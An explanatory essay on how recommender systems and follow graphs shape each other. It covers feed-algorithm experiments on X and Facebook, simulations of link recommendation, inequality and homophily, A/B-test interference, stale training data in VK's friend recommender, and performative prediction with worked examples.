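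The explanation probably fits X better than it fits Facebook in 2020. Friends and family still supplied most of what people saw in their Facebook feeds around then, so the algorithm had fewer chances to introduce users to strangers through posts. People You May Know had shaped Facebook's friend lists, but the Meta experiment didn't undo that for anyone. The null result also concerns attitudes, which may be slow to change for reasons unrelated to the graph. The result is compatible with lasting algorithmic follows but isn't evidence for them.

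The experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook didn't normally use. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), report that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study period to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. This mainly weakens the findings about content, but the effect on attitudes might also have been different in an ordinary period.

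Both experiments are also limited because they changed the feeds of individuals while most other users kept the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Meta study leaves out the possibility that algorithms change what people post. Follows raise a similar problem. A user who moves to the chronological feed still sees reposts by people who found the original posts through the algorithm, and may follow the people who wrote them. These follows would be mediated edges, and their number might fall only if everyone switched.

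### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The researchers randomised which feed people used during the experiment, but people had chosen their own feed before it. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for news. They may also have wanted more control over what they saw, and may respond differently to unfamiliar posts. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry in political attitudes remained, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

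Another possibility is that the algorithm causes a burst of follows when people first use it and adds few afterwards, much as People You May Know had a backlog of possible friends to suggest. If it kept adding conservative follows at a steady rate, long-time users should have had more of them than people who had used it for seven weeks. They had fewer, 9.8% against 11.7%, although a gap this small could be chance and the two groups weren't alike to begin with. An early burst would also explain why seven weeks without the algorithm made so little difference, since the people who stayed on it wouldn't have been adding many follows either. The early follows would still persist, but the graph would drift less over time than the seven-week result suggests.

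The evidence that users keep these follows is also less direct than some descriptions of the study imply. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, St. Gallen, reports as a finding that users continued to follow the activist accounts after the algorithm was switched off. But the researchers collected the follow lists only once, after the experiment, so they couldn't track whether anyone kept a particular follow. Nor did they switch the algorithm on for a group of people and then off again. They infer persistence because people who left the algorithm followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who stayed on it. A more direct test would assign new users to a feed at random, later move half of those on the algorithm to the chronological feed, and collect everyone's follow lists at each stage.

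In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), outside expert Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that the participants already used X frequently, so the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. She added that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades in the long term. Another outside expert, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, expected the direction of the political effect to vary between countries and platforms, because ranking by engagement amplifies whatever is already prominent. *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm*, a blog post, objected that the recommender has probably changed a lot since the experiment in 2023.

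No one appears to have repeated the experiment yet, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, October 2026) simulates what might happen if a whole platform changed its feed. The paper fits a model to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When all the simulated users were switched to a chronological feed, they spread their attention over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, with a modest loss of engagement. The result suggests experiments on individuals can miss effects on the network as a whole. But the model tracks retweets, not follows, and assumes users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so it leaves out the step in which a stranger's post creates a new tie.

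## What the loop does to a network over many rounds

Each new follow changes which accounts a friend-of-friend recommender can suggest next. Suppose Ana follows Ben, Ben follows Carla, and Carla follows three chefs. The recommender can't suggest the chefs to Ana because they are three steps away. If Ana accepts a suggestion to follow Carla, the chefs become candidates. If Ana has 200 followers, Carla also becomes a candidate for up to 200 more people, since she is now two steps from each of them.

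Over many rounds, such changes could reshape the whole network. Researchers worry that a few creators will get most of the attention, that minority groups will become less visible, and that groups will drift apart. De Pasquale and colleagues note that rich-get-richer effects make it harder for new creators to get noticed.

The Twitter launch study and the X experiment each lasted only weeks, so most evidence about longer periods comes from simulations.

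### A network that grows with and without recommendations

Zhang, Lu, Wang and Curmei built a simulation of this kind for *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*. They extended a model of network growth that Jackson and Rogers proposed in 2007. Ties in it are mutual, like Facebook friendships, and each user has a group and a fixed embedding. Each step of the simulation has three phases:

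1. **Meeting strangers.** The model draws 100 existing users at random for each newcomer, who is more likely to connect to those with similar embeddings.
2. **Meeting friends.** The model then draws 100 friends of the newcomer's new friends, and the newcomer connects to each with a probability of 5%.
3. **Meeting recommendations.** While the recommender is on, every user, old or new, receives a suggestion and accepts it with a probability of 50%.

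Zhang and colleagues compared two recommenders. The friend-of-friend version picks at random from everyone two steps away. The similarity-based version can suggest anyone, but strongly favours users whose embeddings match. Its probability of suggesting a user is proportional to e^(10s), where s is the dot product of the embeddings, so a user with s = 1.0 is about seven times as likely to appear as one with s = 0.8.

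The simulation starts with two groups of 50 users and adds five newcomers per step. Each version ran with five random seeds. The recommender was switched on for periods of different lengths, and the network kept growing after the recommender was switched off.

### Follows that the recommender causes indirectly

Suppose the recommender links users A and B. Later a newcomer, F, happens to connect to B. A is now a friend of F's friend, so F may connect to A in the meeting-friends phase. The recommender never suggested A to F, but if B is their only common friend, F could not have met A this way unless the recommender had first linked A and B. The resulting tie between F and A is a mediated edge.

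One accepted suggestion can lead to several more friendships. If 40 newcomers connect to B and each has a 5% chance of befriending A, A gains two more friends on average.

Zhang and colleagues measured the contribution of mediated edges by adding a version of the simulation in which newcomers can't meet friends through algorithmic edges. For any measure m of the network, such as segregation:

- total effect = m(with recommendations) − m(without)
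- direct effect = m(with recommendations but no mediated edges) − m(without)
- indirect effect = total effect − direct effect

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that segregation is 0.10 without recommendations, 0.16 with recommendations but no mediated edges, and 0.20 with both. The total effect is 0.10, of which 0.06 is direct and 0.04 indirect. The delayed effect is the change in the total effect after the recommender stops, so if the total effect then falls from 0.10 to 0.03, the delayed effect is −0.07.

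In the simulation, mediated edges made up a growing share of the ties formed in the meeting-friends phase while recommendations ran. When recommendations stopped, that share stayed constant because newcomers could still form ties through the algorithmic edges. The network also returned to its natural course more slowly than in the version without mediated edges. The persistent follows that the X experiment points to could have these effects in the long run, but nobody has counted mediated edges on a real platform.

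### Why inequality can rise after recommendations stop

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly ties are spread among users. It is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one user has nearly all of them. Similarity-based suggestions raised the coefficient both while they ran and afterwards. Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered it at first, but it climbed steeply once they stopped and ended up higher than it would have been without them.

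Unlike Twitter's random walk, the simulated version gives everyone two steps away the same chance of being recommended. This may explain the initial fall, even though popular accounts gained the most from Who to Follow on Twitter.

The later rise comes from a gap between older and newer users. If 100 users have 10 friends each and recommendations double this to 20 for everyone, the Gini coefficient stays at 0. Suppose the recommender then stops, and 100 newcomers join and make 10 friends each. The older half now has two-thirds of all the friendships, and the Gini coefficient is 0.17, although the recommender treated all the original users equally. Without the recommender, all 200 users would have 10 friends and the coefficient would still be 0.

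The delayed effect shrank when Zhang and colleagues made users drop a random friend each time they accepted a suggestion, so it depends on users keeping their old ties. People rarely unfollow accounts, so the main version may be closer to real follow graphs in this respect. But real platforms seldom switch off their recommenders for good, and their newcomers would get suggestions too.

### Concentration on a few accounts

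Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, started from a real graph of 500,000 users and 2.8 million edges from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They altered copies of it to vary the size and behaviour of a minority group. In each of 20 rounds, a random 20% of users saw three suggestions each and accepted one on average. The researchers then retrained the recommender on the enlarged graph.

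Inequality in follower counts, measured by the in-degree Gini coefficient, kept rising in every network tested. It rose fastest with a method that walks back and forth between accounts, as Who to Follow did, and with collaborative filtering, which learns embeddings from patterns in who follows whom. In a network with a small, close-knit minority, the top 1% of that minority received more than 75% of the group's suggestions after only five rounds. Simpler friend-of-friend methods concentrated attention much more slowly.

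How users chose among the suggestions made little difference. However, the simulated users never unfollow anyone or find accounts on their own, so the recommender creates every new edge. Over 20 rounds, it adds about 2 million edges, or 70% of the original number. On a real network, follows from other sources would weaken the effect.

Once attention has concentrated, it may be hard to spread out again. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, showed this for films, using ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. In each round, every simulated user replaced their oldest film with a new one. The recommender suggested films similar to those the user already had, and scored the similarity of two films as

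similarity = number of shared viewers / (viewers of one × viewers of the other)^θ

The parameter θ controls how much the recommender penalises popularity. Suppose a user likes a film with 100 viewers, of whom 40 also watched a blockbuster with 400 viewers and 20 also watched a niche film with 25 viewers. The blockbuster scores higher at θ = 0 (40 to 20), but the niche film scores higher at θ = 1 (0.008 to 0.001).

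In the MovieLens data, the Gini coefficient of film popularity was originally 0.67. Repeated recommendation raised it to 0.88 at θ = 0 and lowered it to 0.31 at θ = 1. When Zeng and colleagues then switched θ, the equal network became fully unequal, but the unequal network recovered only partly. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, arises because a film that loses all its viewers shares none with any other film, so the recommender can't bring it back.

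Follow graphs have a similar problem, because a friend-of-friend recommender can't suggest an account that nobody follows. But these users discard old films at every step, whereas most follows last, so accounts should lose their audiences more slowly than films do. Accounts can also attract followers through search or recommended posts. Keeping inequality at its original level reduced the precision of recommendations by 17% on MovieLens and 12% on Netflix.

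A whole system can become more concentrated without individuals' tastes narrowing. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), a simulation of online shopping, each person bought a wider range of products while total demand concentrated on fewer of them. Tumblr's suggestions may have worked in a similar way, as they led users to blogs that were more varied but also more popular.

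### How the feed and the graph divide attention

A content recommender can concentrate attention even if it never suggests accounts to follow. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds on a simulated platform of 1,000 users over 30 days. Users reacted to posts at random, so no creator was better than another.

| What the feed shows | Gini coefficient of creators' exposure | Creators shown at least once |
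|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from anyone | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| Most popular posts from anyone | 0.85 | 29.2% |
| Posts that similar users liked | 0.26 | 100% |
| Mainly followed accounts, newest first | 0.37 | nearly 100% |
| Mainly followed accounts, most popular first | 0.73 | nearly 100% |

Ranking posts by popularity turned luck into lasting visibility. Two hours after a post appeared, the correlation between its popularity so far and its later exposure was already 0.98. When the feed ranked everyone's posts, which creators benefited was largely unrelated to the follow graph. When it ranked mainly posts from followed accounts, nearly all creators reached someone, but well-connected creators gained an advantage. The best-connected 5% reached up to about 40 percentage points more of the users than they did when the feed showed the newest posts first.

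These advantages might compound if exposure led to follows, which would give the best-connected creators an even larger audience in the next round. Morini and colleagues didn't test this because their follow graph never changes. In simulations with more users, the two popularity feeds also differed less, and a popularity ranking of followed accounts became almost as selective as a ranking of all accounts.

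### Minorities and segregation

Homophily is the tendency to connect with people in one's own group. Fabbri and colleagues measure it as the share of a group's follows that go to its own members, minus the group's share of all users. A group that makes up 10% of users and sends 50% of its follows to its own members has a homophily of 0.4. A negative value, which the researchers call heterophily, means that members follow their own group less than its size would predict.

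In the simulations, a homophilic minority received more than its share of suggestions, and a heterophilic minority received less. A rough calculation with the two-step walk shows why. Suppose the minority is 10% of users and half of its follows go to other minority users, while majority users follow both groups in proportion to their size, so 10% of their follows go to the minority.

- A walk from a majority user ends in the minority with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.
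- A walk from a minority user does so with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The homophilic minority makes up 10% of users but gets about 16% of suggestions, averaged over all users. Its members promote one another, and anyone who follows one of them soon gets suggestions of others. By the same calculation, a minority that makes up 30% of users but directs only 5% of its follows to its own members gets about 24% of suggestions.

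This advantage isn't universal. When Zhang and colleagues paired a homophilic minority with a heterophilic majority, friend-of-friend suggestions raised the majority's visibility more. A majority user in that network has mostly minority friends and is already connected to many of those friends' minority friends, so the remaining friends of friends are more often from the majority. Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) also found in *Link recommendations* that suggestions can make minorities less visible, especially when both groups are heterophilic. Group averages also hide how unevenly visibility is spread within a group. If most suggestions that point to a minority point to the same 1% of its members, the other 99% may gain little from the group's advantage.

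The type of recommender also affects segregation. In Zhang and colleagues' main simulation, similarity-based suggestions increased homophily, because people with similar embeddings usually belonged to the same group, while friend-of-friend suggestions decreased it. Both effects faded after the recommender stopped, unlike the effect on inequality. Mediated edges were biased in the same direction as the suggestions that led to them. About a third of the ordinary ties that newcomers made through friends crossed between groups. The share was lower among mediated edges from the similarity-based recommender and higher among those from the friend-of-friend one. In other simulations, Koley and Digrajkar found that recommendations separated groups less when they started after users had formed their own ties.

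Segregation can also come from users' own preferences. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) separates choice homophily, which comes from those preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from the network and its algorithms. It also shows that measures based on all ties to date are slow to reflect change. Suppose 700 of the first 1,000 ties are within groups. If a new recommender leads to an even split among the next 100, the within-group share of all ties falls only from 70% to 68%, although the share among new ties is already 50%. The paper therefore measures bias from the rates at which within-group and between-group ties are currently forming.

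### Would it happen without a recommender?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that reposts, rather than recommendation algorithms, are the main cause of unequal follower counts and politically divided networks. They filled a simple platform with 500 simulated Americans, each controlled by a language model with a profile based on survey data, who could write posts, repost and follow. By the end, the top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, the Gini coefficient was 0.83, and about 92% of ties joined people on the same political side. They conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". In their explanation, reposts show users new people to follow, so posts that provoke a reaction also shape who follows whom.

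Their platform did have a simple content recommender, though, which filled half of every ten-post feed with high-engagement posts by strangers. When the researchers replaced these with the newest posts by strangers, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. The average user had 6.9 followers either way. In this simulation, then, much of the concentration came from ranking by engagement.

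The objection holds up better for segregation, which didn't fall without engagement ranking. Showing users more posts from the other political side barely changed it either, presumably because the simulated users kept choosing to follow people like themselves. Inequality also remained considerable without engagement ranking, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51, so ranking can't explain all of it. But the simulated users are language models playing Americans, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that such agents are hard to check against real behaviour.

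Follower inequality can grow without engagement ranking in the main feed, as it did on Bluesky. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network's structure, notes that the default feed shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports strong growth in follower inequality during the surge of new users after the 2024 US election. Recommendations may still have contributed, because starter packs were creating a large share of Bluesky's follows by then, and users could also choose algorithmic feeds.

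*Meritocracy versus Matthew-effect* (2025) compared several real networks and found that follower counts were more unequal on platforms built around content, such as the Chinese video site Bilibili, than on those built around personal connections, such as early college networks on Facebook. This fits the idea that recommended content concentrates attention, but the difference could also arise because people use a video site differently from a network of classmates.

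### Why tests on live platforms misjudge these effects

A before-and-after comparison accurately measures a recommender's effect only if the network would otherwise have stayed the same. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a user's friends are also friends with each other, would have fallen without recommendations. Comparing step 50 with step 400 therefore made the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering look about twice as large as it was. The same comparison showed a decrease for similarity-based suggestions, although they had raised clustering above the level it would otherwise have reached. The comparison worked well for homophily, which barely changed under natural growth. The short window in Su and colleagues' Twitter study limited the error from natural change.

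Platforms more often run A/B tests, which randomly give one group of users a feature and compare them with a control group. The comparison assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but on a network it often does. If the recommender suggests Carla to Ana and Ana follows her, Carla gains a follower even though she is in the control group. Because of this effect, called network interference, the control group doesn't show what the network would look like without recommendations.

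Zhang and colleagues simulated A/B tests and corrected the results for interference, for example by discounting the algorithmic edges that the control group received. The tests still overstated the effect of similarity-based suggestions on homophily and understated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions. They also underestimated the inequality that both recommenders would produce among users who received suggestions. In most cases, the errors grew over time.

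A second kind of interference passes through the training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call it symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose a new algorithm explores more, and data from its users improves any model by 6 points, while data from the old algorithm's users improves any model by 2. If everyone switched, the better data would add 6 − 2 = 4 points. In a test with half the users on each algorithm, both models train on the pooled data and improve by (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 points, so the test shows no difference between the groups and misses the gain from switching.

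Brennan and colleagues found signs of this on a recommender with millions of users. The test assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Among countries using the old algorithm, those whose viewing overlapped more with countries using the new one also watched more of the recent content. This is a correlation across countries, and the researchers don't present it as rigorous proof.

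Treating fewer people solves only part of the problem. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that treated 10% of users, which kept their influence on the shared training data small. The researchers still expect that some spillover made the measured effect too small. Users in a small treatment group also get recommendations from a model trained mostly on everyone else's data, so they don't experience what would happen if the whole platform changed.

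*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposes another remedy, which is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same group. Facebook has run many such tests, but *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), which describes its method, warns that clustering makes estimates noisier, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit of removing bias. Platforms can also train each algorithm only on its own users' data, though each model then has less data and may perform worse. The follow graph would still connect the two groups, because their users can follow one another.

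Measuring effects on creators requires another design, because users in both groups see the same creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes how the Chinese video platform Kwai also split its creators, showing each group of users only videos from its own set of creators. This lets researchers compare what happens to creators under two algorithms, but it leaves each group of users with fewer videos to choose from.

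## Why a model trained on an earlier graph makes worse predictions

A model trained on an earlier graph can make worse predictions because its graph snapshot, embeddings and weights are out of date. It also has no data on users who joined later, and its training records contain only what an earlier recommender showed. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how the Russian social network VK handles most of these problems in its friend recommender, which uses a GNN covering 194 million users and 28 billion edges.

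### New accounts

Suppose Nina joins VK the day after the engineers take a snapshot of the friendship graph, and adds ten friends that week. The snapshot contains none of her friendships, so the model learns nothing about her until the next training run.

Many models learn a separate embedding for each user and would have none for Nina. VK's model gives her one, but it is nearly meaningless. A full table of user embeddings would take more than 200 GB, so the engineers use a shared table of about two million rows. A hash function maps each user's ID to three effectively random rows, which the model combines. Nina's rows hold values the model learned for other people.

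The model can still use a few facts about her, such as age and gender. Utushkin and colleagues trained a version with only basic features like these and no user embeddings. Its AUC was 0.524, compared with 0.628 for the full model, so it kept about a fifth of the full model's advantage over guessing. They treat this as a rough guide to how well the model can serve newcomers. A full training run takes 63 hours, and how long people like Nina have to wait depends on how often the engineers start one.

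### Missing follows

An old snapshot also leaves out new follows by existing users, such as Maya's football follow. This changes her embedding a lot because she followed only three accounts before, so the new one makes up a quarter of the average. If she had followed 300, it would make up about 0.3%. An old snapshot therefore worsens predictions most for people who follow few accounts, many of whom are new users.

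Large GNNs usually average a sample of neighbours to save time. VK's model draws 30 friends per user, so a new friend of someone with 300 friends has a one in ten chance of being sampled.

The graph used in training can also be too recent. Suppose the platform suggested Ben to Ana on 3 March and she accepted. If engineers train on that event using a copy of the graph from June, Ana and Ben are already friends in it. The model then learns that people accept suggestions of their existing friends, which is useless for predicting new friendships. VK's system avoids this by looking up the graph as it stood 30 minutes before each past suggestion, a gap that allows for delays in updating the live graph. Training on the final graph instead reduced the AUC from 0.628 to 0.591. A model therefore needs the graph from just before each past event for training, and the current graph for new predictions.

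### Stored embeddings

VK computes its embeddings in advance, which takes 6.6 hours for all users. An earlier VK system, described in *GNN Applied to Ego-nets for Friend Suggestions* (2024), rebuilt everyone's suggestions once a day in a run of about ten hours.

Each new friendship makes many stored embeddings out of date. VK users have about 144 friends on average. If Ana and Ben become friends and each has 144 others, up to 290 embeddings go out of date. These include their friends' embeddings as well as their own, because a two-layer GNN also uses friends of friends to compute each embedding. The engineers recompute the embeddings on a schedule instead of updating the affected ones after each new friendship.

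Utushkin and colleagues argue that the delay is acceptable for friend suggestions because friendships change more slowly than what people want to see in a feed. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the delay reduces accuracy, and the argument is weakest for new users, whose friend lists grow fastest.

### Old weights

Even with a current graph and fresh embeddings, a model can be wrong about how the graph relates to future follows. Suppose a user follows five accounts that follow Carla and none that follow Elif, but Elif covers a topic the user likes. When the model learned its weights, the platform had no people recommender, and 2% of such users followed accounts like Carla's while 3% followed accounts like Elif's. The platform then launches a friend-of-friend recommender, which can suggest Carla but not Elif. The follow rate for accounts like Carla's rises to 4% and the rate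 for accounts like Elif's stays at 3%, but the old weights still rank Elif first.

These numbers are made up, but Twitter's launch of Who to Follow also increased the share of new follows that closed triangles. *COPF* (2026), a paper on link prediction in changing graphs, cites that launch as an example of a recommender changing the data it later learns from.

The relation can also reverse. After a few months, most users who wanted to follow Carla have done so, and the rest have already seen her account and not followed it. The follow rate for accounts like hers might then fall to 1%, and a model retrained at the peak would overestimate it.

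If the launch had doubled both rates, the model would still rank the two accounts correctly and its AUC wouldn't change, but its calibration would suffer because its predicted rates would be too low. X, for example, uses the predicted chance of a follow to rank posts. If that prediction is half what it should be, posts that lead to follows rank too low.

### Records of what an earlier recommender showed

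VK's model is trained on 1.4 billion records of suggestions shown to users over three years. A suggestion counts as a success if it led to a friendship and as a failure if the user ignored or hid it. The log contains only pairs that the platform suggested. The engineers chose this so that the model, which ranks suggestions, would train on the same sort of pairs it later scores.

Past data becomes a poor guide to new suggestions when the platform changes how it picks them. Suppose an earlier recommender suggested mostly friends of friends, and suggested strangers only if they were famous. Users accepted 10% of those strangers. A new model trained on this data, with no information about fame, would learn that users accept about 10% of all strangers, but they accept only 1% of the ordinary strangers it suggests.

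De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on such logs can also err the other way, underestimating creators whom earlier systems rarely showed. Chen and colleagues explain that even with unlimited data of this kind, the model that best fits a biased log differs from the one that best fits users' actual preferences. Unless the platform shows some suggestions at random, a newer log has the same problem, because it contains only what the newer recommender showed.

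### When predictions change the outcome

Old snapshots, embeddings and weights would cause errors no matter what had changed the graph. A different problem arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. For example, if a platform predicts that users will like Carla, it shows her to more people, and more people follow her.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, trace the problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to the forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true after people react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's vote share, and the actual share is then R(p), where both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous,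 its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p. A forecast at that point is correct even if publishing it changes the result.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. In their framework, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

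θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can change when the parameters change by one unit. The change in the data is the shortest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
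- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If γ is high, even a small move away from the best parameters is costly, so a change in the data can't pull them far.
- β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit. If β is high, a small change in the data can have a large effect on the best parameters.

Each retraining then cuts the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous value, so the model settles quickly if the data respond weakly to it.

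*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) applies the same idea to professional networks, where predicting that two people will connect can change the chance that they do.

### A follow rate that depends on its own prediction

Suppose 4% of users would follow an account each week if the platform never recommended it. This is its organic rate. The platform shows the account more prominently when the predicted rate θ is higher, so the actual rate is

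0.04 + 0.5θ

Engineers train the first model on data from before the recommender existed, so it predicts 4%. Once the platform uses that prediction, the actual rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. Each retrained model then predicts the latest actual rate.

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| After one retraining | 6% | 7% | 1 |
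| After two | 7% | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| After three | 7.5% | 7.75% | 0.25 |
| Stable point | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The stable point solves θ = 0.04 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.08. If the loss is (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a follow and 0 otherwise, then γ and β are both 2, and γ/β is 1. A change in θ shifts the follow rate by half as much, so ε is 0.5. This is below γ/β, so the theorem's condition holds, and the error halves with every retraining.

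After retraining, the final model predicts the actual rate exactly, but the recommender has raised that rate to 8%, twice the organic rate. If the platform switched off its recommender, the model would still predict 8% when the actual rate was 4%, an error twice as large as the initial one. The 8% is therefore a poor measure of how much users like the account.

In general, if a one-point rise in the prediction raises the actual rate by b points, the stable prediction is the organic rate divided by 1 − b. At b = 0.9, it is ten times the organic rate. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimated that US house prices move by about 15% of any change in the value displayed on the property site Zillow. If b were 0.15 for follows, the stable prediction would be 4.7%, against an organic rate of 4%. But b may be higher on a social platform,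 because users can hardly follow an account without seeing it, while house sellers have other sources of information.

The stable predictions may not rank accounts in the order users would choose on their own. If b is the same for every account, all the rates rise by the same factor and the order is right. Hardt (2026) concludes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining eventually ranks items by quality, even if the recommender's influence is much stronger than quality's. He also shows that this can fail when the recommender's influence varies between items. An account with an organic rate of 5% and b = 0.2 settles at 6.25%, while one with 4% and b = 0.5 settles at 8% and overtakes it. On Twitter, users accepted suggestions of popular accounts far more often than suggestions of other accounts, so b probably varies.

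Hardt also shows how to recover the organic rate. In the table, the first two retrainings raise the prediction by two points and then by one. Dividing the second increase by the first gives b = 0.5, and 6% − 0.5 × 4% gives the organic rate of 4%. This works only if nothing else changes between retrainings, so an election or a holiday would make the result wrong.

A model can also lower its loss by changing what users do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In the example, the average squared loss at the stable point is 0.074. A model that always predicted 0% would bring the follow rate down to 4% and have a lower loss, 0.04, because rare events are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't produce this model, since it ignores the model's effect on the data, but an engineer who compared models by their loss after launch might pick it.

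### When retraining doesn't settle

If b is above 1, the predictions keep rising until something else limits them, such as the number of users. With an actual rate of 0.04 + 1.2θ, they rise from 4% to 8.8%, then to 14.6%. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop the rise. With a suitable penalty, the predictions in this example settle at 5%, but the actual rate is then 10%. The model would still rank accounts correctly if b were the same for all of them.

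Real recommenders also respond in jumps, because they either suggest an account or don't. Suppose a platform suggests an account only if its predicted rate is at least 5%, and that the actual rate is 6% with suggestions and 4% without. If the model first predicts 4%, the platform never suggests the account, and the rate stays at 4%. A first prediction of 6% would also stay accurate, because the platform would then suggest the account. The account's growth therefore depends on which prediction the platform started with.

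Jumps can also keep retraining from ever settling. Suppose the platform shows an account widely if it predicts that at least 5% of viewers will follow, and otherwise shows it only to likely fans. When the platform shows the account widely, only 3% of viewers follow because many aren't interested. When it shows the account only to likely fans, 7% follow. A model retrained on the latest data would alternate between predicting 3% and 7% forever.

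In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) propose a remedy in which the platform retrains on all past data, not just the latest, and picks at random from the models this produces. On average, no single model would then have done better on the resulting data, however the data respond to predictions. In the example, the predictions settle near 5%, which is right on average, although the actual rate is 3% or 7% in any given round.

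The original theorem fits follow graphs only loosely for two other reasons. First, it requires a loss with γ above zero, which neural networks such as GNNs generally don't have. Perdomo and colleagues show that without this, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. Second, the theorem assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use, but a follow graph contains edges that earlier models helped create. Farina and Perdomo extend their own result to data that depend on all past models, but nobody has shown that retraining on a real follow graph settles.

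### Accuracy that the recommender creates

At a stable point, new data never contradict the model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. A model can appear accurate even when it has learned nothing. Suppose users like two accounts equally, and 5% would follow each one. A model that assigns scores at random ranks one above the other and has an AUC of 0.5. If the platform then shows the higher-scoring account more often and the follow rates become 8% and 2%, the same random scores have an AUC of 0.66.

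van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start to act on it. They give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital predicts which cancer patients will live longest and gives radiotherapy only to them. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, as the model predicted, so it looks accurate even though it has harmed them.

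A drop in accuracy can also be a sign that a recommender works. In the follow-rate example, the first model predicted 4%, but the actual rate was 6% because its suggestions led to new follows. If the rate had been 4%, the suggestions would have had no effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, which make cases like the predicted one more common, from self-defeating loops, which make them rarer. People recommenders can produce both. Once Ana follows Carla, the platform can't suggest Carla to her again, so the easiest successes disappear and the outcomes of the remaining suggestions are harder to predict.

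Using a mathematical model and tests on synthetic data, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov found in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (2024) that a self-reinforcing loop can shrink a model's errors towards zero while the data shift. Zillow may have had a milder version of this problem. Malik and Manzoor argue that its algorithm underestimated its errors because it checked its estimates against sale prices that those estimates had influenced. After Zillow updated the algorithm in June 2021, its average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, but the range it displayed around each estimate grew from 22.7% to 24.7%. That would make sense if the earlier range had been too narrow. Malik and Manzoor treat this as suggestive, not as proof.

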